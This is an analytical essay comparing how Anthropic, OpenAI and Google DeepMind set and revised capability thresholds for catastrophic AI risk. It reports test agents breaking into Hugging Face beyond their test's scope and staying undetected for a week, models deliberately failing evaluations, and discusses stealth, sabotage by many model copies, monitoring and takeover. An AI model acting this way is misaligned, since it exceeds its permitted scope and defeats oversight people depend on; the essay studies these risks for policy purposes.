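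The agents were trying to complete the test they had been given, in a way its designers had not permitted. They do not seem to have been seeking power or freedom, and there is no sign of a long-term plan against OpenAI. An AI system may therefore commit a crime against a real company without the kind of hidden aim that tests for scheming are meant to detect.

The incident also shows that a model can take unsanctioned action in the real world without reaching any developer's highest threshold. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical for cybersecurity, and Astra was not involved. The harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the break-in does not refute the claim that a catastrophe needs more capability.

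It does expose gaps in how the thresholds apply.

| Company | Condition in the framework | Difficulty raised by the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The system has extensive access to sensitive assets | Agents can take access that nobody gave them |
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment | The agents were being tested, which may not count as deployment |
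| Google | Risk at the stealth level must be acceptable before release or high-risk internal use | The rule does not cover further development |

OpenAI deserves some credit for warning in 2025 that a model might get past its sandboxes. But at the High level, its framework required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, and the failure happened during testing. Testing a misaligned system can itself be dangerous, because testers deliberately give it difficult goals and powerful tools.

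OpenAI took a week to trace the attack, but the delay could reflect weak monitoring more than skilful concealment, so it does not prove that the agents had reached Google's threshold. The delay does suggest that the stealth a model needs depends on how well its developer monitors it, just as the minimum capability for cyberattacks depends on how good the world's defences are.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face breach led to a series of admissions about similar behaviour, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and a count of incidents is weak evidence of their severity. But if the allegation is roughly right, unsanctioned action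 happened repeatedly.

### Whether takeover needs much more than stealth

An AI takeover would require far more than breaking into a company and remaining unidentified for a week. The system would have to keep control while governments and companies tried to shut it down. It would need computing power, electricity and money, and probably people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Chip factories and power stations still depend on human workers, so a hostile system that disabled society too early could lose its own supply of chips and electricity.

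OpenAI's top tier for loss of control reflects part of this argument, since one of its examples is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". The Hugging Face agents did not show that ability. OpenAI contained them after it identified them, and nothing suggests they tried to build a lasting base elsewhere. On this view, Google is right to expect severe harm only from much more capable models.

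The opposing argument is that a catastrophe might not require any single system to be very capable. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies work quickly, can share what they learn, and are likely to have similar tendencies because their weights are the same. At Hugging Face, more than half the agents joined in. If moderately capable systems did much of the work in AI companies, banks and governments, a shared fault could affect many important decisions before anyone understood the cause.

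However, having more copies does not always help a hidden attacker. Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy acts independently and has a 1% chance of carrying out a lasting act of sabotage and a 2% chance of being caught instead.

| Copies that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds and none is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% |
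| 700 | More than 99.9% | Almost zero |

If the sabotage works only while nobody suspects anything, a large group of copies is less likely to succeed than a small one, because somebody will almost certainly catch one of them. If catching one copy does not stop the others, or does not undo what they have done, a large group is nearly certain to succeed. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how developers respond when they notice a problem. A company that can quickly pause every copy of a model and inspect its past work is much safer than one that treats each case as an isolated fault.

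The argument from numbers is most persuasive for Anthropic's scenario. Sabotaging a successor model could take one successful change, and the successor would then have the ability that the original model lacked. The argument is weaker for an open takeover, because a thousand mediocre strategists working together may not plan as well as one good strategist. The agents' coordination over 70,000 messages is impressive, but they used it to investigate a test.

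### What the companies now rely on

OpenAI's recent practice depends less on capability thresholds than its framework does. In a post of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would apply whether or not the model had reached High in cybersecurity.

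OpenAI has also changed how it contains models. In its November post on managing risk, it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. It judges whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access", which is closer to Anthropic's approach than OpenAI's 2025 threshold was.

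Propensity has already affected a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A less capable model with the same tendency might also deserve to be held back, but a threshold based on hacking skills would miss it.

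Outside evaluators have begun to check the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

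None of the four claims is that the models lack the ability, so the evaluation could strengthen the case for using OpenAI's current models without showing how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, and thezvi argues the access falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

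The three positions have different weaknesses as minimums for catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold is deliberately low and takes account of how people use a system, but it should also cover access that a system can obtain for itself. Google's stealth level is a useful warning about less severe harms. Google's claim that severe harm requires a model capable of transforming AI research is plausible for a takeover but less so for sabotage, where one well-placed change might be enough. OpenAI's trigger covers models that can break out of their restrictions, but not models that the company trusts enough to give access.

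## What happened to the thresholds when models came near them

A company may revise a threshold because it has learned more about the danger, or because a model is about to cross it and the safeguards would be expensive. Either way, the old and new wordings imply different claims about the minimum capability a catastrophe needs, and comparing them shows which claims the company stopped defending. Many of the revisions came as the companies' tests became less able to show that a model was below a threshold.

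### From "below the threshold" to "we cannot rule it out"

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the testers draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to test versions of models without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. Staff also had to map the likely threats and informally forecast whether further training would change the result.

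Testers can easily miss an ability. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

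Anthropic also gave up measuring its safety margin. The 2023 policy required a buffer so that tests would give a warning well before a model trained with six times the effective computing power could reach the threshold. Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict such a buffer, and version 2.0 removed the requirement. Early-warning thresholds still depend on a margin of this kind, and after 2024 Anthropic did not know how large its margin was.

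OpenAI made a more damaging misjudgement in 2026. Constantin writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

As models improved, Anthropic's findings became less definite. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both of its automated research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, staff had to judge directly whether it could replace a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do so, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

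Whether a company can rule out that its model has crossed a threshold depends on its tests as well as on the model's capabilities. If two companies had equally capable models, the one with better tests might be able to show that its model was below the threshold while the other could not. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if staff could not show that it was below. The company expected that it might do this for "a substantial period" without any model being demonstrably close. It gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model was below the threshold.

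OpenAI's framework is less strict about uncertainty. Its duty to halt development did not apply to Astra until OpenAI had decided that the model was Critical. Google includes uncertainty in one of its definitions. A model reaches the stealth level when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold only as a precaution. If nothing bad then happens, that is weak evidence about the minimum capability a catastrophe needs, because the model may never have reached the threshold.

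### Alert thresholds, saturated tests and models that notice

Google's alert thresholds give more warning the further they sit below the CCL. Suppose, with invented figures, that the CCL corresponds to a score of 90% on some test, the alert is set at 60%, and scores rise by 10 points with each new model. The alert then comes three models before the CCL. If Google moves the alert to 80% after a model passes it, as its framework allows, the next alert comes only one model before the CCL.

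An alert threshold also stops distinguishing between models once they all reach it. Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in November 2025, and a stronger successor would probably reach it too. Google then has to rely on its closer assessments, which are slower and involve more judgement.

The same problem arises when a test is saturated, meaning most new models score near the maximum. OpenAI dropped its capture-the-flag hacking exercises for this reason. For example, suppose staff think a new model has a 20% chance of being at a threshold, and a model at the threshold passes their test 95% of the time.

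| How models behave on the test | Result | Chance that the model is at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models below the threshold pass 10% of the time | Fails | 1% |
| Models below the threshold pass 10% of the time | Passes | 70% |
| Models below the threshold pass 90% of the time | Passes | 21% |
| Models below the threshold pass 10% of the time, and a model at the threshold deliberately fails 30% of the time | Fails | 9% |

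In the third row the test is saturated, so passing it gives staff no new reason to think the model is above the threshold, but they can't say that it is below.

The fourth row shows why it matters that models can recognise tests. A low score used to be strong evidence that a model lacked an ability, but it is weaker evidence if the model might be hiding that ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them and current methods of auditing their alignment to degrade further.

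### How the wording changed

A revision can raise, lower, narrow or clarify the claimed minimum. It raises the minimum if a model must now be more capable before the threshold applies, and lowers it if a less capable model now qualifies. It narrows the claim if the framework covers fewer weapons, attackers or routes, and clarifies it if the framework states the same minimum more precisely. Adding a threshold counts as lowering the minimum, because no level of that ability would previously have triggered the safeguards it requires.

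| Version | Change | Effect on the claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Raised |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI research | Lowered |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Lowered |
| Anthropic 2.1 | Splits the research threshold in two | Clarified |
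| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Drops nuclear and radiological weapons | Narrowed |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the lower research threshold | Raised |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Adds a threshold for sabotage by AI systems | Lowered |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Defines a doubling as overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | The model must replace a scarce expert, but the weapon can be less destructive | Raised for the model, lowered for the harm |
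| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress must also double the fastest earlier pace | Raised |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Removes the Low and Medium levels | Raised |
| OpenAI 2 | Moves help for experts developing novel weapons from High to Critical | Raised |
| OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion; moves nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and self-replication to research | Narrowed |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Drops a separate level for experts developing novel biological weapons | Narrowed |
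| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Adds a level for harmful manipulation | Lowered |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Adds lower, tracked levels | Lowered |
| Google, by 3.1 | Ties severe misalignment to its research thresholds and puts stealth in the lower tier | Raised |

Nine of the 17 changes raised or narrowed the claim. Five lowered it, and all five added a new threshold. The only change in the table that made an existing threshold easier to reach was the smaller harm in Anthropic's version 3.3.

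#### Anthropic

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic judged the danger of misuse against what people could already get from search engines and textbooks. Its later weapons thresholds describe particular attackers and tasks.

Anthropic's change to its threshold for expert weapons teams may have the largest consequences. In 2025, the threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) extended it to expert-backed teams in general, but only for weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model that only speeds up a team's work has not met the threshold.

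Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams comes close to the 2025 wording of the threshold. Anthropic would have had to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the help was not substantial. It expected that level to require its next set of safeguards, ASL-4, which it had never fully specified.

The novice threshold changed less than it might seem, because the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4 already required help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The looser phrase "obtaining, producing, or deploying" paraphrased that threshold. Version 3.0 added the requirement that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

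Anthropic rewrote its research threshold three times in under five months. Version 3.0 kept only the more demanding of the two existing levels and defined it as a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Under that version, a model could also meet the threshold by being able to replace the whole research staff.

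Under that comparison, AI could have met the threshold just by keeping progress from slowing, a case that version 3.4 excludes. That version, from July, also requires a trend that "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, while the April version required only one that "could". Anthropic's changelog does not mention this change in wording.

A company can change the safeguards a threshold requires without changing the threshold. On 14 May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the danger at the novice threshold came from large numbers of people getting an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the model's refusals than because someone stole the model. This reasoning fits the threshold, but the change made the standard easier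 to meet just as Anthropic first had to meet it.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, a beta from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. It allowed the release of models rated Medium, so removing that level in 2025 did not relax any rule on release. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium had played no part in how it ran its safety work. But for weapons, Medium had covered models that helped experts make a known threat, and no level now covers that case.

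Moving expert help from High to Critical mattered more. In the beta, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel biological threat. In version 2, the same kind of help is rated Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous".

OpenAI may since have applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity more loosely than its framework defines it. When it designated Astra, OpenAI described that threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The framework also requires that the flaws be of all severity levels and that the systems be critical. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for the public, but if it judged Astra by the shorter description, it lowered the threshold in practice without revising the framework.

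Google removed figures from its thresholds, a change that fits none of the four categories. Its first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous research acceleration, and version 2.0 described dangerous cyber help as cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. The current text refers instead to "substantial" acceleration and to added expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody outside Google can tell whether these changes raised or lowered the minimum capability. The new cyber wording does describe Google's concern more directly, because a tenfold saving on a trivial attack would not be a catastrophe.

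### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document, which dated largely from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

OpenAI has since adopted new practices for training, but in September it wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

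Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI still believes its 2025 claims about the minimum capability. The staged safety reviews that OpenAI described in November assess whether the protections are sufficient for a given model, and a company can judge that without saying how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the group responsible for the framework, in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

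### Limits on general capability

OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), departs much further from the existing thresholds. It calls for changing limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, as well as the shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Existing thresholds describe separate abilities, whereas a perplexity threshold implies that catastrophe requires a general capability, so several routes to catastrophe may become possible at once.

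Pachocki makes the main argument for this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. It was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Free Press Journal reports his warning that OpenAI does not know which abilities will come next and may not be testing for them.

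If he is right, a company that sets thresholds only for dangers it has already described will miss others. His example from mathematics also casts doubt on alert thresholds. OpenAI gave its models open problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, the model began solving long-standing questions one after another. A dangerous ability that appeared as suddenly could go from well below an alert threshold to well above a CCL between two rounds of testing.

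The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose a number. A limit of 0.7, for example, would rest on a guess about what lies beyond it. Pachocki himself acknowledges, according to The Vanguard USA, that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks and that nobody knows the lowest achievable value. A perplexity limit might also miss a specialised biology model that predicts ordinary text badly but can still help design a dangerous agent.

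Infocom, citing TechCrunch, points out that outsiders cannot currently check the figures because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

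The proposed limits on AI's intelligence relative to people rest on a separate claim. OpenAI argues that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, a large enough gap in intelligence could be enough for a catastrophe, even without a malicious user or a misaligned model. None of the three companies' current thresholds describes such a gap.

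The limits would also move as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably people can detect what a model is doing. Such a limit marks how far developers can go with the oversight they have, so it would be a minimum capability for catastrophe only under a given standard of monitoring.

OpenAI already uses general capability as the trigger for one internal safeguard. It requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the model's score in biology or cybersecurity.

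### Learning or convenience

The timing of Anthropic's revisions looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower research threshold, and version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later. Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5.

But the timing fits both explanations. Staff examine a threshold most closely when a model approaches it, which is also when crossing it would cost the company most. A threshold that seemed clear in 2024 might prove ambiguous when people tried to apply it to a real model. The tendency to raise thresholds doesn't settle the matter either, because better information would mostly move them up if companies had set the first ones cautiously.

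Anthropic said it downgraded self-replication because it no longer thought the ability called for ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI said it moved nuclear weapons to its research categories because it could not study them fully outside a classified setting. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons from Anthropic's policy. They suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

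Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was competition. The company argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That is a reason to change what the company promises to do at a threshold, but it can't justify changing the threshold's description of dangerous ability, because it has no bearing on whether a less capable model could cause a catastrophe.

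Anthropic's second reason, as Williams and Freund describe it, was that crossing a higher threshold under the old policy would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The incentive Anthropic described is a reason to give somewhat less weight to its findings before February 2026 that models were below those thresholds.

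Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it mainly on grounds of feasibility. Williams and Freund report that he stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, considers the highest RAND security level currently impossible, and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming. He acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause whenever risks were too high.

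Critics reply that the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and some have lost trust in its commitments. Williams and Freund share part of this concern, because Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise. They were less worried than others because the second version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an open change to a promise that the company would not have kept. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

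Later events give the defence some support. Since version 3.0, crossing a threshold has committed Anthropic to less, because the company recommends the most demanding safeguards to the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone. If its earlier commitments had discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed, it should have become more willing to do so. In November 2026, it announced that it had met its research threshold, based on what it expected from future models, even though it had made that threshold harder to meet in July. This is a single case, but a company concerned only with avoiding its thresholds would probably have waited for proof.

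What the companies learned therefore explains much of the change in wording, including the new thresholds for sabotage and lesser harms. Cost and competition explain the change in what follows from crossing a threshold, as Anthropic itself says. Two of Anthropic's changes are hard to attribute to either. It dropped the lower research threshold without publishing evidence that a model able to replace a junior researcher was safe. However, the ASL-3 security which that threshold required was already in place, and sabotage reports covered some of the same risks. Anthropic also stopped counting the acceleration of expert weapons teams toward a threshold shortly before it found that a model could speed up such teams.

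An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by assessing each new model against both the old wording and the new. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should explain what it has learned since it wrote the old threshold that makes such a model acceptable. An auditor will be able to make the same comparison for OpenAI when it publishes its new framework, because OpenAI has already rated three models Critical for cybersecurity under the 2025 text.

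## Whether the three sets of claims agree with one another

Companies can set different thresholds without disagreeing about any fact, because they may be answering different questions. This matters when comparing the three frameworks, which often appear to disagree. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies once AI progress doubles in speed, while OpenAI's strictest rule applies only after a fivefold increase.

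### Telling a contradiction from a difference in question

When two thresholds seem to conflict, an auditor can restate each as a prerequisite claim about the same attacker, baseline, task, kind of help and size of harm. If the conflict disappears, the companies were answering different questions. If it remains, they may disagree about the danger, or only about how much danger to accept. For example, two companies could agree that a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year but disagree about whether to release it.

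| What differs | Example | Could both companies be right about the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI | Yes |
| Size of harm | OpenAI counts thousands of casualties, while Anthropic's CB-2 refers to COVID-19 | Yes |
| Attacker | OpenAI's High threshold for weapons concerns novices, while CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams | Yes |
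| Tolerance for risk | One company accepts a danger that another would pay to reduce | Yes |
| Facts | One company expects defenders to contain the damage from a stolen hacking model, and another does not | No |

Claims about a minimum capability rarely contradict each other, even when the levels are far apart. Suppose two companies measure the same ability on a scale from 1 to 10. One claims that no model below 5 opens a route to catastrophe, and the other claims that no model below 8 does. If the second company is right, so is the first, because every model below 5 is also below 8. The two claims contradict each other only if the first company also claims that some model between 5 and 8 opens the route.

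The companies seldom claim that much. Google, for instance, writes only that a model at a CCL "may" pose a heightened risk. A company can set a low threshold out of caution without denying that the danger starts at a higher level. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that the claims are correct. If a model at level 3 could open the route, both companies in the example would be wrong.

### A model that helps novices no more than free models do

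In a hypothetical example, Model C and the free models of 2026 each give a novice an 8% chance of making a known biological weapon.

| What the novice has without Model C | Chance of success | Uplift from Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 6 points |
| Today's tools, without generative AI | 3% | 5 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 4% | 4 points |
| Free models of 2026 | 8% | None |

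Against OpenAI's baseline, Model C adds 6 points and reaches High if that counts as "meaningful" help. Against Google's baseline, it adds 5 points, and whether it reaches the CCL, the TCL or neither depends on the size of the expected harm.

These two baselines are similar but may diverge. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, whereas Google gives no date. Google could therefore include better search engines and other non-generative tools that have appeared since, and if it does, the uplift it measures would shrink as those tools improve. OpenAI's baseline also technically includes GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which probably gave novices little help with laboratory work.

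Anthropic's verdict on Model C is harder to predict. Anthropic mentions the models of 2023 only in a footnote to CB-2, which concerns expert teams and novel weapons, so that baseline does not apply to Model C. CB-1 covers novices but has no stated baseline. Model C could meet CB-1 if "significantly help" means compared with a textbook, but it does not if the comparison is with anything a novice can get free in 2026. Anthropic would probably apply the safeguards anyway, because it tends to treat strong models as CB-1 by default.

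OpenAI could therefore correctly rate Model C High while an outside tester correctly found that it gave no uplift over free models.

Comparing each model with an old baseline helps a company notice many small increases that add up. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise it to 4%, 6% and 8%. A company that acts only on an uplift of at least 5 points will act on the third model if it compares each model with the 2021 tools, but will never act if it compares each model with the one before, even though the chance has quadrupled.

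The drawback is that safeguards on the third model may achieve little if the other models are free and unprotected, because a novice who gets a refusal can switch to one of them. All three companies allow for this, but only when they decide how to respond to a model.

### A model that doubles the pace of AI progress

Suppose a hypothetical Model D automates enough research to double the speed of AI progress for a year, and the trend points to further acceleration.

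| Threshold | Does Model D meet it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Yes | Anthropic's strictest planned measures, and a recommendation of roughly SL4 for the industry |
| OpenAI, High | Probably | OpenAI's High security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | No | No duty to halt development |
| Google, acceleration | Probably, but "substantially" has no figure | Recommended security level 3 |
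| Google, automation | Only if Model D can replace a research team at similar cost | Recommended security level 4 |

OpenAI's example of a model generation would take 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and 10 weeks with Model D. The Critical threshold requires 4 weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic would treat Model D very differently, but their claims could both be true. OpenAI worries that a major acceleration could reach the point where "current oversight practices are insufficient". It puts that point at five times the 2024 pace, which implies that oversight would be sufficient at double the pace. Anthropic says that a developer should have a strong argument for safety by the time the pace has doubled, partly because it expects the acceleration to continue, but it does not say that oversight would fail at that speed.

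The thresholds differ in how much time they would give each company. If the speed of AI progress doubled every six months, it would rise from two to five times the normal pace in about eight months, during which AI would advance by about 26 months' worth of normal progress. Anthropic would begin its extra measures at the start of those eight months. OpenAI's speed test would not require a halt until the fivefold pace had then lasted "several months".

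Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five also can't be compared directly, because the companies measure from different baselines. OpenAI measures from the pace of progress in 2024, and Anthropic from the pace it would expect without AI's help. If extra computing power had already made progress 1.5 times as fast as in 2024, a further doubling from AI would bring it to three times the 2024 pace.

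Anthropic's speed test can also be harder to meet than OpenAI's, because it requires signs of further acceleration. If a model made progress five times as fast and then held that pace, it would meet OpenAI's speed test but might not meet Anthropic's. The model might still meet Anthropic's separate test of whether AI can replace its research staff.

### Why the companies' ratings cannot be compared directly

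The companies have published ratings of their own recent models, but the ratings cover different dangers and express different kinds of finding.

| Company | Model | Rating | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | At CB-1, below CB-2 | Judgement, with some uncertainty |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the automated research threshold | Judgement, with some uncertainty |
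| Anthropic | Expected future models | Automated research threshold met | Forecast |
| OpenAI | Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | Conclusion that the model meets the threshold |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical for cybersecurity | Rating announced at launch |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | At the cyber alert threshold, below the CCL | Early warning |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Possibly at various thresholds | Google could not rule them out |

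Claude Mythos Preview managed feats similar to those that earned OpenAI's Astra a Critical cyber rating, but it has no cyber rating because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Someone who counted Critical ratings would wrongly conclude that only OpenAI had built a model with these capabilities.

How confident a company is that a model has reached a level matters as much as the level itself. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was. A company that reports a threshold as soon as it can't rule it out will seem to have more dangerous models than a company that waits for a positive finding, even if their models are identical.

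One remedy would be for a single evaluator to test every company's models against all three frameworks with the same methods. The companies currently lack this information. OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It wants shared standards but accepts that applying them would still take some judgement.

### Which thief each company expects

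The security a company recommends for a model is a second check on its claims, because it indicates who the company thinks could steal the model and do serious harm with it.

| Danger | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | High standard | Level 2+ |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Critical standard, unspecified in the 2025 text | Level 2+, because Google has no separate threshold |
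| Cyberattacks | None | High standard; Critical standard unspecified in the 2025 text | Level 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Roughly SL4 once progress doubles | High standard | Level 3 |
| Fully automated AI research | Roughly SL4 | Critical standard, unspecified in the 2025 text | Level 4 |

OpenAI is the least specific about who might steal a model. It lists the same controls for every model at High, including restricted access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits, and refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001 instead of RAND's security levels. It describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", so an outsider can't tell whether the controls are meant to stop a criminal gang, a state or both. OpenAI also applies the same standard to a model that helps novices make weapons and to one that speeds up research, whereas Google recommends stronger security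 for the second.

Google thinks people with low to medium resources would gain the most from a model at its CBRN level, and that they probably couldn't carry out the kind of theft that an attacker in the third of RAND's five grades could. Anthropic recommends stronger security at CB-2 because the well-resourced groups that could use such a model might also be able to steal it.

These views are compatible because they concern different attackers. The problem is that Google has only one CCL for these weapons, so its recommendation stays at level 2+ for a model that reaches CB-2, even though the likely thief has changed. Google does say that its recommendations are minimums, which its actual security may often exceed.

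Their security recommendations for AI that speeds up research depend on how much a thief would gain from the weights alone. Google recommends no more than level 3 because it expects a thief to gain less from the weights alone than from the whole research system around them. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 and doesn't discuss this question. A developer could test Google's expectation by giving a capable team the weights without the company's internal tools, then measuring how much faster the team worked.

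Anthropic and Google may disagree about insiders. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, it reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did "not significantly affect the risk level". For models with similar abilities, Google's level 2+ adds measures against insiders, such as a dedicated insider-risk team. The two positions are consistent if Google mainly has less sophisticated insiders in mind, but it doesn't say so.

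The claims come closest to contradicting each other on hacking. Google's case for moderate security relies partly on defenders limiting the damage after a theft, whereas OpenAI considers new kinds of cyber operation especially serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Suppose a state stole a model with Astra's abilities. A company confident that defenders would keep the damage below severe harm would contradict one confident that they would fail.

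Neither company claims to be that confident, and Google's view also depends on how much it values innovation. To test the factual part, one team could use an unrestricted model to attack realistic networks, including old equipment that takes months to update, while another team defended them with the best available AI tools.

Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 also depends on politics, since it matches security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If every leading AI power joined such a regime, Anthropic would recommend less protection for the same model, because members would not have to guard against theft by one another.

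### Whether each framework agrees with itself

OpenAI expects High to come before Critical, which is why it treats High for self-improvement as a time to prepare. But for weapons, High concerns help for novices, while Critical mostly concerns help for experts. A specialised design tool that only experts could operate might therefore reach Critical without helping novices. OpenAI would still have to apply the rules for Critical, but it would have had no earlier warning. Anthropic's CB-2 could also be reached before CB-1 for the same reason.

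Other companies don't agree on this order either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that Microsoft assigns the same level, "high", to helping an expert with a novel weapon and helping a moderately skilled person with a known one.

Google's order has a similar weakness. Google describes its research CCLs as "higher capability levels" than its stealth TCL, but the two measure different abilities. A narrow system that designed better chips might accelerate AI progress without being able to deceive its overseers. If a shortage of computing power was holding research back, a model could also replace research teams at the same cost without speeding up progress, and so reach Google's automation level before its acceleration level. That reversal would do little harm, because the automation level already has the stricter security recommendation.

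Each framework also treats some similar dangers differently.

| Company | Inconsistency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, but High for self-improvement does not | A model could assist every researcher without those safeguards if it was poor at hacking |
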